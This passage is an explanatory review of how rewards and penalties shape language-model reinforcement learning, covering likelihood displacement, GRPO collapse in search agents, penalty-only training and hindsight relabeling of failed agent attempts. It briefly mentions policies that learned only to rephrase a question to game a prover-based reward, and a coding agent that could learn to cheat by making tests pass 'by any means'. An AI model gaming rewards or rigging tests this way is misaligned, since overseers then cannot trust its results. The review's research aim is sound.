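Setlur and colleagues trained a network to predict progress and used its predictions to train language models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters on math problems. Test accuracy was more than 7% higher than with outcome rewards alone, and training was about six times as sample-efficient. The 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both models, even though the trained policies soon overtook it. When the researchers rewarded a strong prover's chance of success instead of the change in that chance, the policies learned only to rephrase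 the question.

The smaller model also provides some evidence of suppression relative to the fine-tuned model it came from. After training on outcomes alone, it was less likely than that earlier model to solve a problem at least once in 64 or more attempts. With progress rewards, it did better than the outcome-trained model at every number of attempts tested, up to 128. The researchers suggest that outcome training made the attempts less varied. Both rewarding successes and penalizing failures can have that effect, so the result doesn't isolate the harm done by the failure label.

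Estimates of progress don't help if neither the policy nor the prover ever succeeds, because every value is then zero. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a model on a graph-search task that it could not solve. Progress rewards and VinePPO both failed, as did a method that encouraged more varied attempts. Adding easier versions of the task to the training data worked, although adding only very easy ones did not. They tested only one task, but the result fits the example with X. An agent that learns to use test output on easy bugs will fix a hard bug more often after writing a test for it, and training on the same outcome label can then start to favor writing the test.

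## How penalties on wrong answers affect a language model's right answers

A penalty on a failed attempt also changes the probability of text that the attempt did not contain. A language model uses the same weights for everything it writes, so an update that makes a wrong answer less likely can do the same to a similar right answer. It can also make the right answer more likely, because the probability that the wrong answer loses has to go somewhere. ("Answer" here means a whole attempt at a question, including the reasoning.)

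### How a penalty reaches similar text

Before producing each token, the model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, called the *hidden representation*. It scores every possible next token by comparing this list with the token's own list of numbers, then converts the scores into probabilities. If two passages have similar representations, an update that changes the scores after one also changes the scores after the other.

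Suppose a right and a wrong answer have reached similar points, and training penalizes the token that comes next in the wrong answer. If the update changes only the tokens' own lists, the effect on the right answer's next token is roughly

change in log-probability = −(step size) × (overlap of representations) × (overlap of errors)

The *error* has one entry for each token the model could choose. The entry is 1 minus the model's probability for the token in the answer, and 0 minus the model's probability for every other token. If the model gives three tokens probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the error is (0.4, −0.3, −0.1) when the answer has the first token and (−0.6, 0.7, −0.1) when it has the second. The overlap between two errors is the sum of the products of their matching entries.

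| Model's probabilities | Right answer's token | Wrong answer's token | Overlap of errors | Right answer's token becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | First | First | 0.26 | Less likely |
| 20%, 50%, 30% | First | First | 0.98 | Less likely, by nearly four times as much |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | First | Second | −0.44 | More likely |

Penalizing a step that the right and wrong answers share therefore hurts the right answer, especially if the model was unsure of that step, but penalizing a different choice at the same point helps it. The last column assumes that the representations overlap positively. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found that more than 99% of overlaps were positive for one model and data set.

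### Likelihood displacement in preference training

Researchers knew that training could make good responses less likely in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) before they looked for the same problem in GRPO. DPO trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and increases the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's. That ratio can rise while both probabilities fall. If the preferred response drops from 10% to 5% and the rejected one from 10% to 1%, the ratio rises from 1 to 5, and other responses gain 14 percentage points.

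Razin and colleagues named this fall in the preferred response's probability *likelihood displacement*. To show how little it takes, they trained models on a single prompt with one-token responses. The prompt was a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. These are some of the largest drops they saw during training, averaged over ten prompts:

| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
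|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 99% → 3% | Other spellings of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 98% → 39% | Other spellings of "Sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 85% → 1% | Another spelling of "No", but also "Yes" |

The first row is harmless because the model still agrees. In the last row, training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" made it more likely to say "Yes". The researchers attribute this to the difference between the two tokens' lists. Suppose one entry in each list measures negation and is 1 for "No", 2 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes" (invented numbers). Subtracting the entry for "Never" from the entry for "No" gives −1, so training moves the hidden representation away from negation. That changes the score of "Never" by −2, "No" by −1 and "Yes" by +1. "No" gains on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains more. Training also adjusts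 the tokens' own lists in favor of "No", which may or may not offset this.

The same thing happened when Razin and colleagues used DPO to try to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals. Training cut the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The models had written the responses themselves, so displacement does not require text from another source.

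To find the pairs responsible, the researchers summed the hidden representations along each response and measured how much the two sums overlapped, relative to the size of the preferred response's sum. Pairs with higher scores caused larger drops in the preferred response's probability. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the drops, so the similarity that matters is in the model's representations rather than the text. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores (adjusted for length) raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it.

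### Penalties on unlikely answers

Penalizing a wrong answer can also lower the probability of a right answer that is nothing like it. Researchers call this the *squeezing effect*. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats the term as another name for likelihood displacement, but the two effects arise under different conditions.

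A penalty on one option raises the scores of the others in proportion to their current probabilities. Here is one large step against an option that the model almost never picks:

| Option | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Model's favorite, also wrong | 70% | 80% |
| Right answer | 20% | 14% |
| Another wrong answer | 9% | 6% |
| Penalized wrong answer | 1% | 0.2% |

The penalized answer started with a probability of only 1%, but the right answer's probability fell by six percentage points because the most likely answer's score rose much more than the right answer's did. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that also take images, similarly finds squeezing when the rejected response is an "easy negative".

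Training on fresh attempts makes this less common. A policy writes an answer with 1% probability about once in 100 attempts, so training seldom penalizes that answer. With a fixed data set, training can penalize it every time it reaches the pair that contains it. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) gives a similar reason why DPO works better on fresh responses. For fixed data, it proposes training the model to produce the rejected responses before penalizing them. This makes those responses more likely beforehand, so other responses lose probability more slowly.

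### Right answers under GRPO

GRPO uses fresh attempts, so squeezing should affect it less, but the model's right and wrong answers to a problem are often similar. Deng and colleagues measured the effect with the single-update test mentioned earlier. They ran it on each math problem that had both right and wrong answers among eight samples, resetting the model each time.

After an update that penalized wrong answers, the right answers to many problems barely gained probability, and for a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model they often lost some. The researchers call this *lazy likelihood displacement*. When they repeated the update without penalties, the right answers to many of those problems gained several times as much probability. On some other problems, a math-trained model's right answers gained less without penalties than with them, which would be expected if those penalties fell mainly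 on wrong choices.

The right answers gained least on problems where the wrong answers were partly correct. One wrong answer about the graph of a quadratic erred only in the last count, giving 20 instead of 21. Another reached the right answer, 770, several times but kept checking until it hit the length limit. A third gave the right answer in the wrong format. These are selected examples, and the researchers did not report how often such near misses occurred.

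Their theorem gives a more general reason. A right answer gains less when the wrong answers' tokens have representations and errors similar to its own. The gain also depends on the size of the penalties, and support from other right answers increases it. The proof assumes that the hidden representations can be adjusted freely and that no two answers begin with the same token. It therefore covers steps that resemble each other, but not word-for-word shared openings like those Sullivan and Koller studied.

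Deng and colleagues used the theorem to give each problem a score and tested the scores on two models. Of the 47 problems for the math-trained model, six of the ten with the highest scores were also among the ten where right answers gained least. For the DeepSeek model, the overlap was five out of ten. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about two in each case.

### Penalizing only some of the tokens

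The theorem also gives each token in a wrong answer a score that estimates how much penalizing that token would hurt the right answers. One problem was to count the odd primes below 30. A wrong answer listed the primes correctly but left 29 out of its list of odd numbers, so it counted 8 instead of 9. Its high-scoring tokens included "odd", "prime" and "intersection", all of which belong in a correct solution.

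Deng and colleagues' method reduces the penalty on tokens whose score is above a threshold, which is based on how strongly the right answers' tokens support one another. It multiplies their penalty by 2 × |0.5 − p|, where p is the share of right answers in the group. If four of eight answers are right, these tokens get no penalty, and if one or seven are right, they get three quarters of the usual penalty.

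In the single-update test, removing the penalty from the selected tokens helped the right answers on every problem. Removing it from the same number of random tokens helped much less. The researchers then trained several models in full. The table shows average scores on five math benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Selective penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 9.46 | 11.72 | 12.66 |
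| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 23.06 | 26.96 | 28.48 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.36 | 33.88 | 36.30 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.10 | 41.14 | 41.94 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, harder training problems | 19.10 | 37.80 | 39.60 |

The selective penalty did better each time, but the gains are small and uneven. All of the 3-billion-parameter model's gain came from one benchmark, AMC, where its score rose from 35.0% to 47.5%. AMC scores come in steps of 2.5 points, so this was probably five more problems out of 40. The model got worse on two of the other four benchmarks. On the first set of training problems, most of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's gain came from one extra AIME problem. The formula for reducing the penalty also mattered. With p as the multiplier, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 40.60, below plain GRPO.

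Weakening every penalty on wrong answers can lower a model's scores. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 41.14 with GRPO, 40.00 when the researchers reduced the penalty on every token of the wrong answers, and 39.84 with no penalties. The penalties seem to do more good than harm, even though penalizing steps that also appear in right answers makes those answers less likely than they would otherwise be.

### Collapse in search agents

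The harm can be much greater when the model uses a search engine. In *Search-R1*, a 2025 system, a model writes a query, reads passages from Wikipedia, and then searches again or answers. When it is trained with GRPO, the reward often collapses to zero. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trace this collapse to likelihood displacement.

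The researchers describe three phases in a typical run. At first, the reward rises but the log-probability of right answers stays flat. From about step 60 to step 120, the reward keeps rising but the log-probability steadily falls. After that, the log-probability drops sharply, the updates become enormous, and the model starts to produce nonsense. The researchers call this a "death spiral". As the model assigns lower probability to its own text, its errors grow, and so does the harm each penalty does to similar text. In the three-token example, the overlap rose from 0.26 to 0.98 when the probability of the shared token fell from 60% to 20%.

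Search agents are prone to this for two reasons. First, their wrong attempts often begin well. By step 140, the first search in about 60% of wrong attempts retrieved the same documents as the search in a successful attempt. Second, the agents have to continue from retrieved passages they did not write, and they give their own next words a lower probability after more rounds of searching.

The researchers repeated the single-update test on 50 questions at several stages of training, leaving out questions where every attempt had the same result. Late in training, right answers lost probability on more than half of the remaining questions. The first search also lost probability faster than the step after it, as expected if penalties on good searches cause the decline.

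However, good first searches became more common in wrong attempts even as the probability of their exact wording fell. A policy can spread its probability over many wordings of the same query, so each wording can become rarer without the behavior becoming rarer. The figures from before the collapse therefore do not show that the policy searched less well, although the collapse did destroy useful behavior.

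The researchers added a term to the training objective that discourages drops in probability. It applies only to actions whose total log-probability has fallen, in attempts with an advantage of zero or more. If the log-probabilities of an action's three tokens change by −0.3, +0.1 and −0.1, the total change is −0.3, so the term penalizes the two drops. If they change by −0.3, +0.5 and −0.1, the total change is positive and the term does not apply.

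| Model | GRPO, best result before collapse | With the added term |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.312 | 0.360 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.336 | 0.441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.350 | 0.480 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.396 | 0.483 |

The figures are the average share of exactly correct answers across seven question sets. A version that protects the final answer less than the searching and reasoning raised the first model's score further, to 0.440. Part of the gain probably comes from longer training, since every run without the term collapsed within 300 steps.

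The experiment supports the view that falling probabilities lead to collapse. It is weaker evidence that penalties on good searches cause the fall, because the added term protects successful attempts but leaves the penalties on failed ones in place. Other researchers have attributed the collapse to differences between the software that generates attempts and the software that trains on them. But PPO is more stable in the same setting, and it is not obvious why such a mismatch would affect PPO less.

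### Training on penalties alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, found that a model trained on nothing but penalties improved, which suggests that penalties on wrong answers don't mainly damage right ones. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on its wrong answers, each with a reward of −1, and another only on its right answers, each with +1. Both copies made fresh attempts at the same 7,500 math problems.

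| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Rewards only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Penalties only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |

Training with penalties alone raised the model's accuracy on MATH by 12.5 points, almost as much as GRPO did, although it never rewarded a right answer. It also left pass@256 unchanged, while training with rewards alone lowered it by 5.7 points. On AMC23, pass@256 stayed at 100% with penalties only and fell to 92.5% with rewards only. The AIME figures are less reliable, because the gap between 46.7% and 53.3% is two problems out of 30.

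The explanation lies in where the probability goes. Suppose a model can take two right routes and one wrong one, and training takes one large step:

| Route | Before | After penalizing the wrong route | After rewarding the first right route |
|---|---|---|---|
| First right route | 50% | 62% | 68% |
| Second right route | 30% | 31% | 18% |
| Wrong route | 20% | 7% | 14% |

The reward lowers the probability of every other route, including the second right one, so repeated rewards can leave the model with one way of solving each problem. The penalty raises the probability of the other routes, and most of the increase goes to those that were already more likely. Zhu and colleagues measured variety by the *entropy* of the model's predictions, which is high when probability is widely spread. Entropy fell quickly with rewards only and stayed close to its original level with penalties only.

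The arithmetic is the same as in the squeezing example, but here the model already gave the right routes the highest probability. Penalties redistribute probability according to the model's existing probabilities, so they work best when it already tends toward right answers. The researchers tested only Qwen models, which are strong at mathematics. One of them, Qwen3-4B, can reason at length but did not do so in this experiment. Training on penalties alone raised its accuracy on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it gets when it reasons at length, while training on rewards alone did not improve its accuracy.

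Penalties also have little effect on tokens that the model is almost sure of. A penalty lowers a token's score in proportion to one minus the token's probability, so the effect is 40 times weaker at 99% than at 60%. Penalizing a wrong answer therefore does little damage to the routine wording and basic algebra in it.

Performance declined after hundreds of steps of training on penalties alone, but not when training also included rewards at a tenth of their usual weight. This mixture matched or beat GRPO in nearly every comparison, with pass@1 of 76.6% on MATH and pass@256 of 56.7% on AIME 2025.

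The harm from training without penalties is harder to see in accuracy on a single try. Zhu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model did worse on MATH when trained with rewards only than with GRPO, but slightly better on AIME 2025 and AMC23. In Deng and colleagues' experiment, removing penalties lowered the average over five benchmarks by 1.3 points. They graded one answer per problem, so they could not have seen the loss of variety that shows up in pass@256.

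### Plausible wrong answers as examples

Wrong answers that closely resemble right ones should cause the most displacement, but models may also learn the most from them. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) studied this with multiple-choice questions, training one copy of a model on correct answers and another on incorrect ones. For each question, they picked the option whose log-probability under the first copy most exceeded its log-probability under the second.

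The original model, Mistral-7B, scored 60.0% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Training on correct answers raised this to 66.3%, and adding the copy trained on incorrect answers raised it to 81.2%. Increasing the number of incorrect answers from 64 to 128 added nearly 15 points. So few examples can hardly have taught the model much science, and Hamdan and Yuret conclude that they brought out knowledge it already had. The copy trained on incorrect answers may also have learned what the wrong options in this kind of test look like.

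They then compared three kinds of wrong answer. For the question "Which substance is a compound?", the right answer is table salt, and a near miss is "salt water", another option from the same question. The other two kinds were wrong answers to different science questions and phrases from an unrelated test, such as "is playing the piano". Near misses raised accuracy the most, but even the unrelated phrases raised it to about 70%.

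This method never penalizes anything. The second copy learns to imitate wrong answers, and the subtraction happens only when the system chooses an option, so displacement cannot occur in the copy trained on correct answers. The experiment shows that near misses carry a lot of information, but it does not show that lowering their probability is safe. The answers were also only a few words long and contained no reasoning that right and wrong answers could share.

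*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* comes closer to testing this, because it uses plausible wrong answers as the rejected responses in DPO. To produce them, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and a reversed reward, which was highest for a wrong result reached by convincing reasoning. The preferred responses were right answers from the model they wanted to improve, which had already gone through reinforcement learning.

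| Average over seven benchmarks | Before DPO | Ordinary wrong answers rejected | Plausible wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 45.1 | 44.4 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 36.7 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 28.0 | 27.4 | 28.3 |

These averages are higher than the paper's because the paper divides the sum of the seven scores by eight. Ordinary wrong answers made every model worse, and one model much worse. Plausible wrong answers improved every model by less than a point, which could be chance. The abstract gives a larger improvement of 2.03%.

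Penalizing the plausible wrong answers did no more damage than penalizing the ordinary ones, so similarity to right answers cannot be all that matters. Penalizing the plausible ones may have lowered the probability of the preferred responses harmlessly, as in the "Yes" example, but the researchers did not report those probabilities. The plausible answers also had different mistakes, more often a false fact or a misused theorem than a flaw in logic. A penalty is most likely to help when it targets a specific wrong choice, such as a false fact.

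Some evidence suggests that penalties help DPO models on unfamiliar tasks. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the effects of the preferred and rejected responses during training. The penalties worked against the rewards early on but later helped shape behavior outside the training distribution, which may partly explain why DPO generalizes better than training on good responses alone.

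### Shared steps and wrong choices

Splitting the penalty on a wrong answer into two parts explains most of these results. Penalizing the wrong choice makes the right answer more likely, but penalizing the correct steps that both answers share makes it less likely. The net effect depends on how sure the model is of the shared steps.

Suppose a right and a wrong answer share 90 tokens and then differ at one decisive token. If we use the overlaps from the first table and count only matching positions with equally similar representations, the decisive token contributes −0.44, which favors the right answer. If the model gives each shared token a probability of 99%, the shared tokens contribute about 0.0002 each, or 0.018 in total, so the penalty helps the right answer. At 60%, they contribute 0.26 each, and two are enough to outweigh the decisive token. All 90 contribute 23.4, so the penalty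 hurts the right answer far more than it helps.

That would explain why training on penalties alone worked for a strong math model, which probably has high confidence in most of its steps, and why search agents collapsed as their confidence in their steps fell. It would also explain why Deng and colleagues' selective penalty did better than weakening every penalty, which reduces the penalties' useful effect too. But nobody has tested the explanation by measuring a model's confidence in the steps that right and wrong answers share and comparing the damage at different confidence levels.

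Model size is a less convincing explanation. Search agents collapsed at both 3 and 7 billion parameters, which is within the range of the math models (0.5 to 3 billion for Deng and colleagues, 4 and 7 billion for Zhu and colleagues). The length of training may matter more, because displacement that looks minor over a short run could become serious in a longer one. Most of the math models trained with selective penalties ran for only about 40 steps, while the search agents collapsed after 200 or more and the model trained only on penalties declined after hundreds.

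The studies also measured different things. The single-update test measures the log-probability of a right answer's exact text. If that falls by 5, the text becomes about 150 times less likely, but the chance of solving the problem may not change if other right answers become more likely. Pass@k counts any right answer, so it would not show the loss of a good opening as long as the model could still reach the answer another way.

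Neither measure directly shows suppression, which here means that the policy takes a particular correct step less often. The count of good first searches comes closest, but it covers only failed attempts. A better test would train two copies of a model on the same problems, penalizing whole wrong answers in one and only the part from the first error onward in the other. It would then count how often each copy takes the steps that the right and wrong answers shared.

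## Exploratory attempts whose benefit comes later

A failed attempt can be useful even when none of its steps belong in a correct solution. If a coding agent's patch breaks three tests, the test output may show where the bug is and help the next patch succeed. Labeling the first attempt 0 leaves out that benefit. It can also make the agent less likely to try similar things, so it may never find out whether they were worth trying.

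### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this problem the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and then avoided cold stoves too. A learner that overrates an option keeps choosing it and discovers the mistake, but one that underrates an option stops choosing it and so collects no evidence that would correct the mistake. This biases learners against new and risky options, even if they don't dislike risk.

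Suppose many agents try a new repair method that works half the time. Each agent makes two attempts and estimates the method's success rate from its own results. Agents with at least one success then make eight more attempts. The table shows the average final estimates under three rules for agents whose first two attempts both failed.

| First two attempts | Share of agents | Rule: stop after two failures | Rule: two more attempts | Rule: eight more attempts |
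|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two failures | 25% | 0% | 25% | 40% |
| One success | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Two successes | 25% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| All agents | 100% | 40% | 46% | 50% |

The average is correct only when the number of attempts doesn't depend on the early results. If the agents' familiar method works 45% of the time, the first rule makes a quarter of them abandon a better method after two attempts. The middle rule illustrates Denrell's later finding, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, that the bias remains even if the learner chooses the option less often instead of avoiding it.

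This effect can occur in reinforcement learning because the policy makes its own attempts and rarely retries an action that has a low probability. It doesn't occur when a learner trains on a fixed set of recorded attempts, since the learner's estimates don't affect which attempts it sees. The effect can occur even if every label is correct. More attempts would fix the error here, but in the earlier case of a step that needs a skill the policy lacks, they would only confirm the low estimate.

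Denrell and March found that the bias shrinks when learning is slower, less precise or based on less reliable memory. In training, smaller updates should have a similar effect. However, the learner also persists longer with options that really are bad. In the example, giving every agent ten attempts removes the bias, but a method that never works then gets ten attempts instead of two.

### Relabeling a failure with the goal it reached

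Another approach keeps the failed attempt and changes its goal. A hockey shot that misses to the right would have scored if the net had been further right. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, used this idea to train policies that take a goal as part of their input:

1. The policy attempts to reach a goal.
2. The training program stores each step with that goal and the reward it earned.
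3. The program picks a state that the attempt did reach, recalculates the rewards as if that state had been the goal, and stores the steps again.
4. The policy trains on both versions.

The simplest test of relabeling used a row of bits, where each action flips one bit and earns a reward of −1 unless the row then matches a target. Suppose the row starts at 000, the target is 111, and the policy flips the first bit, the second, and the first again. The row goes to 100, 110 and 010, and each step earns −1. Relabeling the attempt with 010 as its target changes the last reward to 0, so the attempt now contains a success. Without relabeling, a standard algorithm could solve rows of up to 13 bits, which have 8,192 possible settings. With relabeling, it solved rows of up to 50 bits, which have more than a quadrillion.

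The researchers also trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck and lift an object to a point in the air. The arm learned all three tasks almost perfectly with relabeling and none without it. A bonus for reaching unfamiliar states led to some progress, but only on sliding. Relabeling helped even when the target was the same in every attempt, so what the arm learned from reaching the wrong places carried over to the right one.

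They then replaced the success-or-failure reward with one based on the object's distance from the target. Every version they tried failed, with or without relabeling. In some runs the robot learned not to touch the box at all, probably because clumsy pushes in the wrong direction reduced its reward. Here the finer label suppressed exploration, which the uniform label had not done.

### Relabeled failures of language-model agents

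Goals for language-model agents are requests in ordinary words, so reusing a failed attempt requires writing a new request that the attempt satisfies. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) uses language models for this. One model discards attempts with serious reasoning errors and lists what the remaining attempts achieved. A model then writes a matching request, and a different model checks it. For example, if an agent compares seven suppliers but the best one is just over the price limit, the attempt becomes a correct answer to a request without that limit.

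Ding collected 3,000 failed and 500 successful attempts at tasks on WebArena, a set of simulated websites, and tested the trained models on 200 other tasks. About 71.5% of the failures passed the checks. Adding these failures, relabeled with new requests, raised success rates by 7.6 to 8.7 percentage points over training on successes alone. Training on all 3,000 failures with their original requests did 12 to 13 points worse than relabeling, or about 4 points worse than using successes alone. Adding a note that each attempt had failed improved this result by less than a point, and marking failures also did little for the WebShop agents. Some of the advantage of relabeling may come from discarding the worst failures.

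*Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) uses relabeling to build a written knowledge base that agents consult. The method adds notes on what went wrong in a failed attempt, then relabels the attempt with a task it did complete and adds notes on how to do that task. Success rates rose on every benchmark. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relabels attempts by robot policies that follow natural-language instructions. When a policy cannot yet do a task, it trains on the tasks its failed attempts did accomplish, so that its progress carries over to the original task. This could help when every attempt in a group fails and GRPO gets no training signal.

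C is the best candidate for relabeling among the failed repairs in the running example, because it fully answers a request to find the faulty function. B's patch would only satisfy an odd request, such as one for a fix that mishandles a boundary. D correctly answers "make these tests pass by any means", but training on that pair could teach the agent to cheat.

### When relabeling teaches the wrong lesson

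Relabeling can also make chance outcomes look like successes. In *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, Blier and Ollivier (2021) proved that it introduces no bias when each action always has the same result and every goal is reachable. But it fails badly in their example with random outcomes, where one action sends the agent to a random state and leaves it stuck there. With 100 states, that action reaches any particular goal 1% of the time. After relabeling, every use of it looks like a success at reaching the state where the agent ended up, so the policy learns to take it every time.

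*USHER* (Schramm, Granados and colleagues, 2022) describes a more realistic case, in which a robot could take a long safe route to its goal or a short one across a square that stopped it 75% of the time. Only successful crossings reached the far side, so the attempts relabeled with goals there included no failed crossings. The robot learned to prefer the dangerous route. The researchers corrected this by mixing in goals chosen without regard to what happened in the attempt and reweighting the relabeled attempts.

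Language-model agents could make the same mistake on websites that behave unpredictably. Suppose an agent clicks at random and lands on a refund page. A checker would accept that the attempt met the goal "find the refund page", although the same clicks might not work again. Human raters in Ding's study judged 97.1% of the relabeled WebArena requests correct, but a correct request shows only that the attempt met the goal once.

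### Should a failed first attempt share credit for the second?

Relabeling rewards a failed attempt for what it achieved, not for helping the next attempt succeed. In *FC-SWE*, Liufu, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue against rewarding an attempt for that help. Their coding agent submits a patch, and if it fails the tests, the agent starts again from the original code with the failed patch and the test output in view. If the second patch succeeds, the first attempt gets a label of 0 and the second gets a 1. Giving both a 1 would reward a failed patch only because a later one worked, and leaving the first attempt out of training would remove the contrast between the two.

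They trained a 4-billion-parameter model this way and tested it on 500 SWE-bench problems. All the models in the table received the test output before retrying.

| Training | Solved on first attempt | Solved within two | First failures fixed on retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9% | 36.3% | 11.6% |
| GRPO, no retries | 38.9% | 48.5% | 15.7% |
| Retries without seeing the failure | 40.4% | 47.9% | 12.6% |
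| Retries after seeing the failure | 41.7% | 52.8% | 19.0% |

Training with retries uses more attempts than the GRPO run, but the third row suggests that extra attempts alone don't explain the gain. The researchers also chose the final model partly by its results on 100 of the test problems, which may slightly inflate its test score.

In a separate comparison, scoring both attempts by the final result lowered the share of problems solved within two attempts from 54.8% to 51.8%, and the share of failures fixed on retry from 20.4% to 17.7%. This favors scoring each patch by itself, although the difference in problems solved is 15, from one test run of each model.

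Training compares all the attempts at a problem, so the first attempt's update depends on the second's result even when the two are labeled separately. Suppose four first attempts fail and one of the four retries succeeds. By the paper's formula, the success gets an advantage of +1 and each of the seven failures gets about −0.38. If that retry had failed too, every advantage would have been 0. A first attempt whose test output led to the successful patch is therefore penalized because the patch succeeded.

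### Methods that credit early attempts

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes LaMer, a method that gives early attempts part of the credit for later success. The agent gets three successive attempts at a task and writes a reflection after each failure. Credit for a success is multiplied by 0.6 for each attempt back, so if the agent fails twice and then succeeds, the three attempts earn about 0.36, 0.6 and 1.

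The comparison method trained on independent attempts, with the same number per update. These are the success rates of a 4-billion-parameter model:

| Task | Training | First attempt | Within two | Within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Independent attempts | 41.6% | 43.6% | 44.1% |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4% | 52.0% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper | Independent attempts | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
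| MineSweeper | LaMer | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% |
| WebShop | Independent attempts | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| WebShop | LaMer | 67.8% | 84.4% | 89.1% |

On MineSweeper and WebShop, LaMer did worse on the first attempt and much better afterward, as expected if the first attempt partly served to gather information. But LaMer also trains the agent to use its reflections, so the results in the table don't isolate the effect of sharing credit. Training took about twice as long because successive attempts cannot run in parallel.

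*Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) casts doubt on whether agents need credit for later rewards in order to explore. In its experiments, agents without that credit still explored and performed almost as well. Their early choices were somewhat random, so they gathered information without being rewarded for it. This worked only when tasks recurred often enough and the agents had enough memory to use what they had found.

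### How much credit a failure deserves

How much credit a failed attempt should get depends on what the agent is for. If only one patch counts, a rejected patch should earn nothing. *Learning to Correct* (Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that need to succeed within a fixed number of attempts. For these agents, a successful attempt should earn 1, and a failed one should earn the probability that a later attempt will succeed. The paper proves that giving every attempt the final result as its reward produces the same update on average, but with more noise.

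They compare that shared label with two others. One scores each attempt by its own result. The other, called *calibrated*, multiplies each attempt's advantage by the estimated chance that all later attempts would fail, because an early success matters less when a retry would probably have succeeded anyway.

Suppose three kinds of first attempt are equally common. One succeeds. Another fails but reveals a lot, so the retry succeeds 60% of the time. The third fails and reveals little, so the retry succeeds 20% of the time. The table gives each kind's average advantage relative to the other first attempts, before any division by the standard deviation.

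| Label for the first attempt | Success | Informative failure | Uninformative failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own result | +0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Own result, calibrated | +0.40 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Own result plus 0.6 of the retry's | +0.51 | −0.13 | −0.37 |
| Shared final result | +0.40 | 0.00 | −0.40 |

When each attempt is scored by its own result, an informative failure and an uninformative one get the same low label. Calibration reduces the penalty but doesn't distinguish between them, and the proof that it is unbiased relies on the assumption that what happens in a failed attempt doesn't affect the next one. Labeling a failed attempt by the result of its retry distinguishes the two kinds of failure correctly on average, but in a single case an uninformative failure gets full credit if the retry happens to succeed.

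On math problems and text mazes, Ildiz and colleagues found that scoring each attempt by its own result worked better than the shared label, and calibration worked best. Scoring by own result mostly improved first attempts, while calibration did more for retries. On an artificial path-finding task with a very strict checker, scoring by own result did worst. The researchers suggest that it penalized early failures that helped later attempts succeed. Calibration still did best there, which may mean that the first failures were about equally informative. The math and path-finding results come from single training runs.

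These results suggest that sharing credit is most useful when failures differ in how much they reveal. A coding agent gets test output for any patch it submits, and the math model got the same message after every wrong answer. But in MineSweeper, what an agent learns depends on which squares it opens. Jiang and colleagues found that counting 0.9 of the next attempt's success worked best on MineSweeper, while 0.6 worked best on Sokoban, where the whole board is visible. WebShop fits this pattern less well, because it also hides information and 0.6 worked best there too.

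### Variety, information and coverage

Researchers use "exploration" for at least three quantities. *Variety* is how much a policy's attempts differ from one another. *Information* is how much an attempt improves the next one's chance of success. *Coverage*, which pass@k measures, is the share of problems that at least one of many independent attempts solves.

One version of Ildiz and colleagues' path-finding task shows how these can diverge. One of two states just before the goal is a trap, and its position stays the same for both attempts. Here are three simple policies that otherwise make no mistakes:

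| Policy | Variety of first attempts | Success in two independent attempts | Success when the second attempt can use the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes left | None | 50% | 50% |
| Picks a side at random each time | High | 75% | 75% |
| Goes left, then switches after a failure | None | 50% | 100% |

The last policy has no variety in its first attempts and poor coverage, but it makes full use of the information in a failure. In the actual experiment, success leveled off at about 75% before rising further, and the calibrated method passed that level first.

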